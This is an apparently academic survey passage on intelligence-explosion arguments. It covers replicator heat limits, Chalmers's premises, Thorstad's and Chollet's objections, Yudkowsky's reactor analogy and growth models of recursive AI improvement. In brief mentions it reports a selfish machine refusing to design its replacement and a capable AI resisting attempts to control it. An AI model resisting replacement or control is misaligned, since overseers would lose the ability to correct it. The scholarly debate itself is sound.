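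The conversion would take far longer if the robots had to limit their waste heat. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of robots releases about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth already radiates away the energy it gets from sunlight, and it can radiate more only by getting hotter. Any limit on temperature therefore limits how much heat the robots can release per second, and so how fast they can build more robots. If warming were limited to 4 °C, they would need about 20 months to convert the biosphere.

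If warming were limited to about 19 °C, the robots would reach the heat limit when their total mass was only 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things. The remaining seventeen doublings would take about seven months. Each would take about twice as long as the one before, because the heat limit allows the same mass of new robots every second and each doubling needs twice as much. Growth would therefore change from exponential to linear while almost all of the biosphere remained. The robots would still eventually consume it, but someone watching for an exhaustion point would miss the heat limit that slowed them much earlier.

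Freitas calculates the heat by assuming that the robots have converted about half the biosphere when the last cycle begins, and that this cycle consumes the other half. This is close to the resource claim, with one generation as the unit of time. But he doesn't treat the moment as a threshold or apply it to intelligence. He uses it because the last cycle produces the most heat, and he mainly wants to find out whether people could detect the robots in time to stop them.

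Other limits could slow the robots. Existing designs need so much sulphur relative to the supply that waiting for it could make replication up to 41 times slower, though a different design might need less. Robots released in one place and carried by the wind would take about a month to cover the Earth, however fast they copied themselves, but releasing them in many places would largely remove this delay. Slow-acting robots would also have to outpace the biosphere's regrowth, which Freitas estimates would require removing more than 0.4 to 10 per cent of it a year.

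The heat limit is the most important of these results, and it depends heavily on the assumed 100 megajoules. If the processes were a thousand times more efficient, the last cycle could take around 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the environment, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Peter McCluskey objects that the robots could move heat from the places they were attacking to places they had already consumed, though he had not worked out how much difference this would make. He also points out that the robots need not convert most of the biomass quickly, and could begin by cutting much of it into small pieces. They could then do great damage before they used up the stock.

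Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, question the assumption that replicators keep copying themselves. Real ones would probably wear out after a limited number of copies. Their owners might also switch them to other work once there were enough, since replicators are more useful if they eventually build something besides more replicators.

### Does exponential intelligence need exponential resources?

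Jeff Hawkins, the computer engineer behind the PalmPilot who later turned to theories of the brain, argued that resource limits count against an intelligence explosion. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a web page that collects objections and replies, quotes his statement. Hawkins imagined a computer that could design computers that were faster than itself. He thought it might speed up progress for a while, but would not lead to infinitely fast computers or even to ones faster than people could ever build. He argued that "exponential growth requires the exponential consumption of resources", meaning matter, energy and time, and that this consumption always has limits.

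Hawkins is right that growth must stop somewhere, and few people who expect an intelligence explosion would disagree. But the premise about resources is too strong, because efficiency can improve. The 700-fold speed-up in training a model to GPT-2's level came from better algorithms and did not require 700 times as many chips. Hawkins could answer that finding those algorithms took growing amounts of research and computing, and that efficiency also has limits. That is a reasonable defence, but the argument would then depend on measuring how much more efficiency can improve.

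Intelligence may also need more resources than he suggested. Bryson (2019), in *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society*, notes that an agent with 100 possible actions has 10,000 possible two-step plans. Each further step multiplies the number by 100, so an agent that checked every plan would need 100 times the computation to look one step further ahead. Working in parallel doesn't reduce the resources needed, since running two computations at once takes twice the space and energy. Good search methods skip most of the possibilities, though, and Bryson credits human technology to people's ability to search in parallel and share what they find.

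Bryson accepts that systems that learn how to learn can grow exponentially. She argues that human culture has done so since the invention of writing, with global warming and the loss of species among the unintended results. She also expects one source of AI's recent progress, the mining of solutions that people and nature have already found, to level off soon. These points connect growing intelligence with resources and limits, but she never claims that a critical point comes when consumption equals what is left. She discusses a different claim about resources, that AI might take control of them and drive people to extinction, and thinks it unlikely.

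Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) also criticizes the idea as naive. It compares Hawkins's doubts with those that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore expressed in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, and objects to treating intelligence as a single measurable quantity. This objection affects Hawkins's premise too, because without a unit of intelligence, nobody can say how much energy or material doubling it would take.

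The reply in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* accepts that physical limits exist but says, without giving a calculation, that they easily allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system. A brain runs on only about 20 watts, which is one reason to think the limits lie well above the human level. By the figures in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), sunlight reaches the Earth at about 15,000 times the rate at which people used energy in 1998, which leaves room for a little under fourteen doublings of energy use. The Sun's whole output is about two billion times larger again and would allow another 31. How much intelligence those doublings would produce depends on how efficiently machines could turn energy into useful thought, which neither Hawkins nor the reply estimates.

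## The premises of the argument and the dispute over them

Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but he left most of his assumptions unstated. Resources, the subject of Hawkins's objection, are only one of them. A take-off depends on at least eight:

1. Machines can do AI research about as well as people can.
2. More capable machines do this research faster or better.
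3. Each improvement adds more to the power of research than to the difficulty of the next improvement.
4. No slow step, such as a human decision, an experiment or a wait for computing power, holds up the rest of the loop.
5. The cycles of improvement get shorter, or each one brings a large enough gain.
6. There is a lot of room for intelligence above the human level.
7. Energy, chips, materials and data last long enough.
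8. Someone runs the loop, and nobody stops it.

To speed up its work once, a laboratory only needs machines that can do part of the research, which is a weak form of assumption 1, and someone to use them. For the speed-up to compound, better machines must also be better researchers (assumption 2). Only an explosion needs assumptions 3 to 6, and it also needs resources for many rounds of improvement.

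Assumption 5 has a weak and a strong version. Growth can be exponential even if every cycle takes equally long, provided that each brings the same percentage gain. Singular growth is much harder to get because, according to Ord, it requires the time per cycle to approach zero rapidly.

The assumptions also depend on one another. Slow experiments (4) reduce what each improvement adds to research (3), and machines that are very good at research might find a way to avoid those experiments. Multiplying the probabilities of the eight assumptions as if they were independent would therefore give a poor estimate of the chance of a take-off.

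### Chalmers's argument, step by step

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's short passage into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

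- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three are true, there will be AI++. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he could be right even if progress never became fast enough to be called an explosion. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to stop.

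Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. The second argument is weaker because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out, even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, anyone who wonders about it will be living on one where it did. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

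The extension premise requires that AI be made by a method people can easily improve. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers notes, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the simulation more intelligent either. Programs and learning algorithms, however, can nearly always be improved.

For the amplification premise, Chalmers uses AI₁ for the first AI+, AI₀ for its creator, and δ for the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can create a machine that exceeds it by at least δ, and each later machine can do the same, the series eventually reaches AI++. Chalmers allows δ to be a ratio, because an endless series of equal additions might not amount to much. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would increase more than a hundredfold in 49 generations.

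This reasoning assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis, and it combines assumptions 2 and 3. If it is false, the series can level off, as in the earlier example that never rose above 121.

Chalmers's argument works if just one type of system can keep producing better systems of the same type for, say, a hundred generations. The thesis doesn't have to be true of every possible machine. He also shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". If programming ability is self-amplifying, so that better programmers create proportionately better programmers, and some other ability, such as scientific reasoning, rises along with it, then both will explode.

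He sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles:** humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or may set off a series with diminishing returns.
- **Correlation obstacles:** the ability that explodes may have little connection with abilities people care about. A machine might become an ever better programmer without getting better at making peace.
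- **Manifestation obstacles:** disasters, shortages, lack of interest or deliberate prevention may keep anyone from using the ability to build better systems.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks the process is more likely to stop because people or machines choose not to continue. His list of obstacles includes little about slow experiments. He expects the later steps to be quick mainly because the machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

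### Does a better designer make a better designer?

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems relatively small, but Turing's designs led to a computer and the average person's lead to nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024) raises two objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability. In Thorstad's view, many people at the time were more intelligent than Turing but not nearly as good at this kind of design, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all.

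Both objections are right. The thesis is about how design ability passes from one generation of designers to the next, and the example covers at most one generation.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences illustrated the same gap with a parody. A superteacher is someone who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but few people would accept its conclusion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and pupils' brains limit what teaching can achieve.

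So Good's conclusion can't follow from the form of the argument alone. It also needs facts about AI that aren't true of teaching. One candidate is that software can be copied. Every new person has to start learning from scratch, as Yudkowsky points out in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), but a new AI system can start with everything its predecessor knew. Copying explains why gains would accumulate, but not how large the next gain would be. Researchers could study that by comparing what more and less capable AI systems contribute to the next generation.

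### Chess ratings and the problem of scale

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, uses chess to show how the thesis might fail. In a 2018 post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he observes that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose almost in a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Designing machines might have the same diminishing returns. Felten calculates that if the growth rate of intelligence were proportional to its logarithm, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line.

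This feedback is weak. A machine with an intelligence of one million units is 100,000 times as intelligent as one with 10 units, but it improves only six times as fast, because the logarithm of its intelligence is six times as large. Assumption 2 is true in this example because better machines improve faster, but Assumption 3 is false, and there is no explosion.

Felten doesn't know whether machine design works like this, but he finds it very plausible based on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. He concludes that anyone who expects an explosion has to explain why the feedback would be stronger. This is a fair answer to Good's "unquestionably". However, Felten starts from the assumption that exponential growth is the fastest case worth considering, which is too restrictive. He rules out anything faster because intelligence can't become infinite, but growth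 can be faster than exponential for a while and then slow down.

Thorstad finds that in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, as in chess, exponentially more computing power produced only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

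This evidence depends heavily on the scale. Ord pointed out that the same chess programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a lead of 1,000 points means odds of more than 300 to 1. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

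Part of this dispute is therefore conceptual, and more chess data would not settle it. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much a program could contribute to research on better programs. Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth. The 700-fold cut in the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level is a partial answer, but it measures efficiency, which Thorstad could reasonably call another input to intelligence.

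### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish first, and the remaining ones are harder to catch. Research on drugs, crops and chips has followed this pattern, with each advance requiring more work than the last. Thorstad argues that an AI researcher would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who looked for them. Even a slight decline in returns would become large over many cycles of self-improvement.

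This is the best of Thorstad's objections, but it covers only half of assumption 3. In an AI research loop, each discovery also makes the researchers more productive. Suppose that every discovery makes the next one 5 per cent harder and raises productivity by 10 per cent. After fifty discoveries, each new one takes about a tenth as long as at the start. If productivity rises by only 3 per cent each time and discoveries get harder at the same rate as before, a new one takes about 2.6 times as long after fifty discoveries. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already include declining research productivity in their models. The disagreement is over which effect is larger, which is a factual question.

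In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the same balance as a formula in which the rate at which intelligence rises equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the effort devoted to improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Growth is explosive if optimization power rises with the system's intelligence while recalcitrance stays low enough.

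Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad thinks that none of them is strong enough:

- **More data, better hardware and improved brain simulations.** These improvements are plausible, but nothing shows that they would be large or last long enough. An AI could read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library.
- **A single clever insight, or a shift to more general reasoning.** Either might produce a sudden leap, but Bostrom offers no evidence that it will, so this only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.
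- **Moore's law.** Bostrom supposes that a system's capability has been doubling every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with past progress in hardware and software. But by 2014 it took about eighteen times as much research to double the number of transistors on a chip as in 1971.

The last criticism is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per added unit, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 150,000, even though the effort per doubling rose. If transistors are the unit, recalcitrance fell steeply, as Bostrom claimed. Thorstad's stronger point is that transistors are not units of intelligence,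 so the dispute again depends on the choice of scale.

Thorstad also argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. He defines an explosion as accelerating growth that lasts until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he gives a good example of why fast growth is a poor guide to the distant future. A formula that von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 predicted an infinite population in 2026, but population growth slowed. This objection is much weaker against a smaller explosion. Thorstad acknowledges that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A tenfold increase in the pace of AI research that lasted a few years could change the world a great deal without meeting his definition. How much evidence to demand depends on which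 of these claims someone is making.

### Slow steps in the loop

A process with several necessary steps can't finish before the slowest one. Thorstad's example is an algorithm in which only nine-tenths of the work can be sped up. If that part runs ten times as fast, the whole algorithm runs 5.3 times as fast. If that part runs a thousand times as fast, the whole runs 9.9 times as fast, and no further speedup of that part can take the whole past 10 times.

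François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, raises bottlenecks as a general objection to an intelligence explosion. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar argument about current AI models. It says that they become central to developing new ones, but that friction keeps each round of improvement from building fully on the last, and progress looks more linear than exponential.

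Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways round bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. He estimates that progress would speed up perhaps fifty-fold if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments. By Thorstad's arithmetic, that means only about 2 per cent of the work could not be accelerated, compared with 10 per cent in Thorstad's example. Neither number comes from data. The actual share is a factual question, and it can change as researchers reorganize their work.

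Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models the part of research that consists of testing ideas. A researcher with intelligence β, a number between 0 and 1, picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are good, the chance of choosing a good one is

β + (1 − β) × r

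When one idea in ten is good, a very intelligent researcher (β = 0.9) succeeds 91 per cent of the time and an ordinary one (β = 0.1) succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the first progresses 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds nine times, the ratio of the two values of β.

The length of each test matters more. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 when each test took one. These results follow largely from the model's design, in which intelligence can't shorten a test or learn more from its result. Real researchers can sometimes do both, for example by running a small experiment in place of a large one. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, but testing an idea can mean training a model,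 which takes time and many chips.

Thorstad treats physical limits as a separate obstacle. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions. These are good reasons to expect slower progress in hardware, though better algorithms would not face the same limits. Yudkowsky agrees that growth must end somewhere but calls it a fallacy to conclude that anything bounded is harmless, since a supernova's heat is finite but still dangerous. Chalmers also notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but thinks that foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of machines. Whether they would last that long is a quantitative question that bears on assumption 7.

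According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, many people expect that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, while others think such forecasts ignore obstacles that would slow it considerably.

### Faster machines and more intelligent machines

Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. If machines do the research and run on the faster hardware themselves, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Machines could in principle become a million times faster and still have only thoughts that a person could have.

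Hutter examines this difference in *Can Intelligence Explode?* by imagining minds that live inside a simulated world. If the whole simulation runs faster, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their surroundings speed up as much as their thoughts, but they become too fast for outsiders to follow. If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation but less new information for each thought, and at some point more thinking may not help. Extra computing power could also add minds, but a larger group does not always make better decisions.

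Whether a speed explosion counts as an intelligence explosion is partly a matter of definition, and the distinction may matter less in practice. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. It would be far more capable than us even if each of its thoughts were no better than a human's. Speed could therefore make up for a weak assumption 2, but only if assumption 4 were true, because a fast mind still has to wait for slow experiments.

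Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum, which bears on assumption 6. Perfect play exists in noughts and crosses, and no amount of intelligence can improve on it. Perfect play exists in chess too, but finding it by searching every line to the end would take far too much computation. Hutter favours a mathematical definition of intelligence as average success at reaching goals across all computable environments, which gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest score, but no real computer could run it.

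Whether a maximum score rules out an explosion again depends on the scale. If I is the score, the quantity 1/(1 − I) goes from 10 to 100 as I rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and it has no upper limit. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess, but that a tiny lead on that scale might still decide the outcome of a competition between very advanced agents. How close people are to the maximum is a factual question. Hutter doubts that they are near it but can't rule that out, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the limit.

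There is strong evidence that performance above the human level is possible in some tasks. MIRI's reply cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and far surpassed human players in three days. But Yudkowsky himself says this fast progress involved nothing he would even remotely consider a self-improving "seed AI". The example supports assumption 6 for Go, but leaves open whether assumption 3 is true of AI research, which, unlike Go, has no rules that define winning.

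### Hall's search for a universal level

A machine that can build another as capable as itself can't necessarily build a more capable one. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) therefore asks whether there is a level of ability from which a learning system can improve itself without limit. He calls this level "universality", by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory.

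Hall sees serious reasons for doubt. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee. For fifty years, programs designed to learn and improve themselves had eventually stopped improving, including AM and Eurisko, two famous attempts by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Any system that learns quickly must favour some kinds of explanation over others, which limits what it can learn.

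On the other side, Hall points to evolution, which kept producing more complex organisms rather than stopping at single cells. He also points to human technology, which is so far beyond anything chimpanzees have that he thinks a qualitative difference must explain it. He finds science the most convincing example, because individuals forget, get stuck in their ways and die, but the scientific community replaces its basic theories and has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, he argues, they can build a community of such machines.

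Hall concludes that a universal level exists and that an average person may fall just below it. Many machines would have to reach the level of research scientists before unlimited feedback could begin. He expects this to make any take-off slower than other writers imagined.

Universality removes a ceiling on improvement but doesn't determine its speed. Science may have been universal for centuries, but it still took generations to get from Newton to Einstein. Hall's conclusion could therefore be true even if assumption 3 is false. Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems did well. This makes the route to research-level machines shorter than he expected. Whether a universal level exists depends partly on definitions, but experiments can show where machines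 get stuck.

### Chollet and the role of the environment

Chollet has a more fundamental objection than bottlenecks. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which the MIRI reply quotes at length, he argues that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, surroundings and culture. As evidence, he says that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up without human contact never acquire language, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. On this view, improving a machine's "brain" would accomplish little unless everything around it improved too.

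Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He takes it to mean that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky answers that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without patterns, and ours has patterns. A rule that always predicts heads with 73 per cent probability works only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2), gradually adapts to any coin with a fixed bias. People can also recognize alternating patterns that Laplace's rule misses. Some methods are clearly more general than others in our world, so the theorem does not support Chollet's conclusion.

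Yudkowsky's answer to the point about high IQs is also persuasive. The most intelligent people have brains of much the same size, speed and design as everyone else's, so the differences among people tell us little about what a very different mind could do. Similarly, chimpanzees' inability to build a rocket would not have shown that humans couldn't build one.

Chollet's stronger argument is that people build AI together, using books, computers and the work of earlier generations. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. A more intelligent machine would not automatically have more techne. Yudkowsky replies that an AI could be faster than civilization, have direct access to its tools and be specialized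 in programming. He also cites Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess win against thousands of people who chose their moves together. The match shows that groups of people combine their abilities inefficiently, but chess, unlike building AI, needs no laboratories or supply chains.

The two also disagree about how self-improving systems have behaved so far. Chollet considers civilization such a system and says that its progress in science has been linear. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames bureaucracy, without showing that it is the cause. Chollet also makes the broader claim that self-improving systems can't sustain exponential growth in practice, which Yudkowsky counters with the growth of the world economy. That is a good counterexample, but decades of economic growth at a few per cent a year are not evidence for an explosion.

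Much of this dispute is about what counts as intelligence, and settling that would not show how fast machines could improve. The factual question is how much experience of the world an AI needs. As Yudkowsky notes, proving that an AI needs some experience does not prove that it needs enough to slow its improvement much.

### A loop without a self-improving agent

Recursive improvement doesn't require a single AI that sets out to improve itself, like the "seed AI" in Chollet's essay. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI development consists of many separate tasks, which people can automate one by one with specialized systems. One system might write code, another might design experiments, and a third might check results. Together they could produce better versions of all three, although none of them modifies itself or has any goal beyond its own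 task. Drexler's conceptual point is correct, because recursive improvement is a property of the whole development process, whether or not that process contains an agent that wants to improve. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this when he says it matters little whether the intelligence is in one agent or a hundred, provided that together they behave coherently.

Drexler's picture makes assumption 1 easier to satisfy, because no single machine has to match a human researcher at everything. It doesn't make assumption 3 easier to satisfy, since ideas can get harder to find for many specialized systems just as they can for one general system. It may make assumption 4 harder to meet if people still have to connect the parts and approve each step.

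Who decides whether the loop runs also depends on whether the system is a machine with its own preferences or a set of specialized tools. Good worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, and Chalmers lists the same possibility among his defeaters. Specialized tools would have no such preference, so the decision would stay with the people and companies that use them. They could stop, but competition gives them a reason not to. When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would probably not prevent the development of advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Chalmers still thinks a decision not to continue is what would most likely prevent an explosion, and Hutter agrees but doesn't consider such a decision very likely. Facts about algorithms can't settle this dispute over assumption 8,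 because it is about what people will do.

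## Growth models and the condition for acceleration

An intelligence explosion requires each discovery to raise researchers' productivity by more than it raises the difficulty of the next discovery. Since the 1980s, researchers have modeled both effects mathematically to find out how much larger the productivity gain has to be.

### Solomonoff's equations

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) considers what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that the rate of decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, costs would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

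Let c be the size of the research community, starting at 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. The loop then has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The constant A is 0.173, so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A × (c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, the community grows to infinity in a finite time for any positive rate of spending. If one year's budget at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), this takes about 4.6 years. It takes 11 years with a tenth of the money and 21.5 years with a hundredth.

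Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then and 100 million in 2025. If spending from 2025 is ten million dollars a year (the case R = 0.1), the equations reach infinity in about 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also said that, beyond the chip technologies already in sight, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

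The weak point is the second equation, in which twice as many researchers always make costs fall twice as fast, however advanced the technology already is. This implies that ideas never get harder to find. Thorstad's figure for chips, an eighteenfold rise in the research needed for each doubling, contradicts that. Solomonoff worried about a different simplification. He thought doubling the size of an intelligent machine might far more than double its scientific output, because its parts could share ideas much more fully than two people can by talking.

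According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote equations with the same loop in 1999 and 2003, in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law and faster computers supply more AI labour. Ord adds that these early computer scientists allowed a wider range of formulas than economists do now. The choice of formula can determine whether a model has a singularity. For instance, if a quantity y starts at 2 and grows at the rate y × ln y, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date, so it has no singularity.

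### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the Chicago pile

In Solomonoff's equations, the number of researchers grows but their intelligence does not. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that formal models had generally left out what happens when minds more intelligent than people do the research. He asked about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", which includes minds making themselves larger, faster or better designed.

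To illustrate the question, Yudkowsky describes the first man-made critical reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last one it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. A multiplication factor k of only 1.0006 produced these fourteen doublings, an increase of about 16,000 times.

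The doubling was that slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from fission emerge late, when its products break down. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, k was 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the late ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compares an AI that can rewrite its own software or acquire more existing computers to a pile that is critical on prompt neutrons. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories has a much slower feedback loop.

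Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean Fermi's pile as an argument by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, but nobody understands intelligence that well. A capable AI might also resist attempts to control it, which uranium can't do.

He sets out three positions. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns are logarithmic. A million units of mental work would produce about 14 units of improvement, and adding those 14 units to the next million units of work would change the resulting improvement by about one part in a million. In this world, an AI as capable as von Neumann could be built, but millions of them would achieve little more than one would, and it would be cheaper to employ people.

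In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they produce, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. One AI would be a tiny addition to an economy of more than seven billion people, so progress in AI would depend mainly on what everyone else contributed. Hanson still expected the world economy to double every month to a year, compared with about every 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth. But the change would be gradual and spread across the economy, giving people some chance to react.

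Yudkowsky favours the "intelligence explosion", with k well above 1 on short timescales. He answers the evidence from economic history by arguing that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from agriculture or science in bigger or faster brains. He also argues that greater intelligence did not require exponentially more natural selection, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

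The reply about brains shows that an AI would have a way of growing that people lack, but not how much growth it would provide. The evolutionary argument, which Yudkowsky calls incredibly oversimplified, is evidence only about how fast improvements get harder. Natural selection did not become a better designer as brains grew, so the fossil record can't show how strong the feedback loop would be if the designers improved too.

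Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about how strong the loop is and whether it runs inside one AI project or through the whole economy. These questions are separate, because a loop spread over thousands of firms could still be explosive.

### Deriving the condition

Economists usually start from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning the amount of AI work that a given quantity of computing yields. Research raises it at the rate

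dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce about 1.5 times as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 29 per cent.

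With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, progress therefore slows down. Machines change this because they supply labour themselves. If they do all the research, L equals the quantity of compute C multiplied by A, since doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The condition λ > β is equivalent to the exponent 1 + λ − β exceeding 1, and to the ratio r = λ/β exceeding 1.

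The ratio r is the number of extra doublings of efficiency that eventually result from permanently doubling research labour. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI research labour at no extra cost, so r plays the same role as k in a reactor. Some papers, including Ord's, instead use r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but they generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

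In that case, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so the next one takes 0.933 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the times form a geometric series that adds up to 6/(1 − 0.933) months, or about 7.5 years, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. The table shows how many years each case takes to reach a given improvement.

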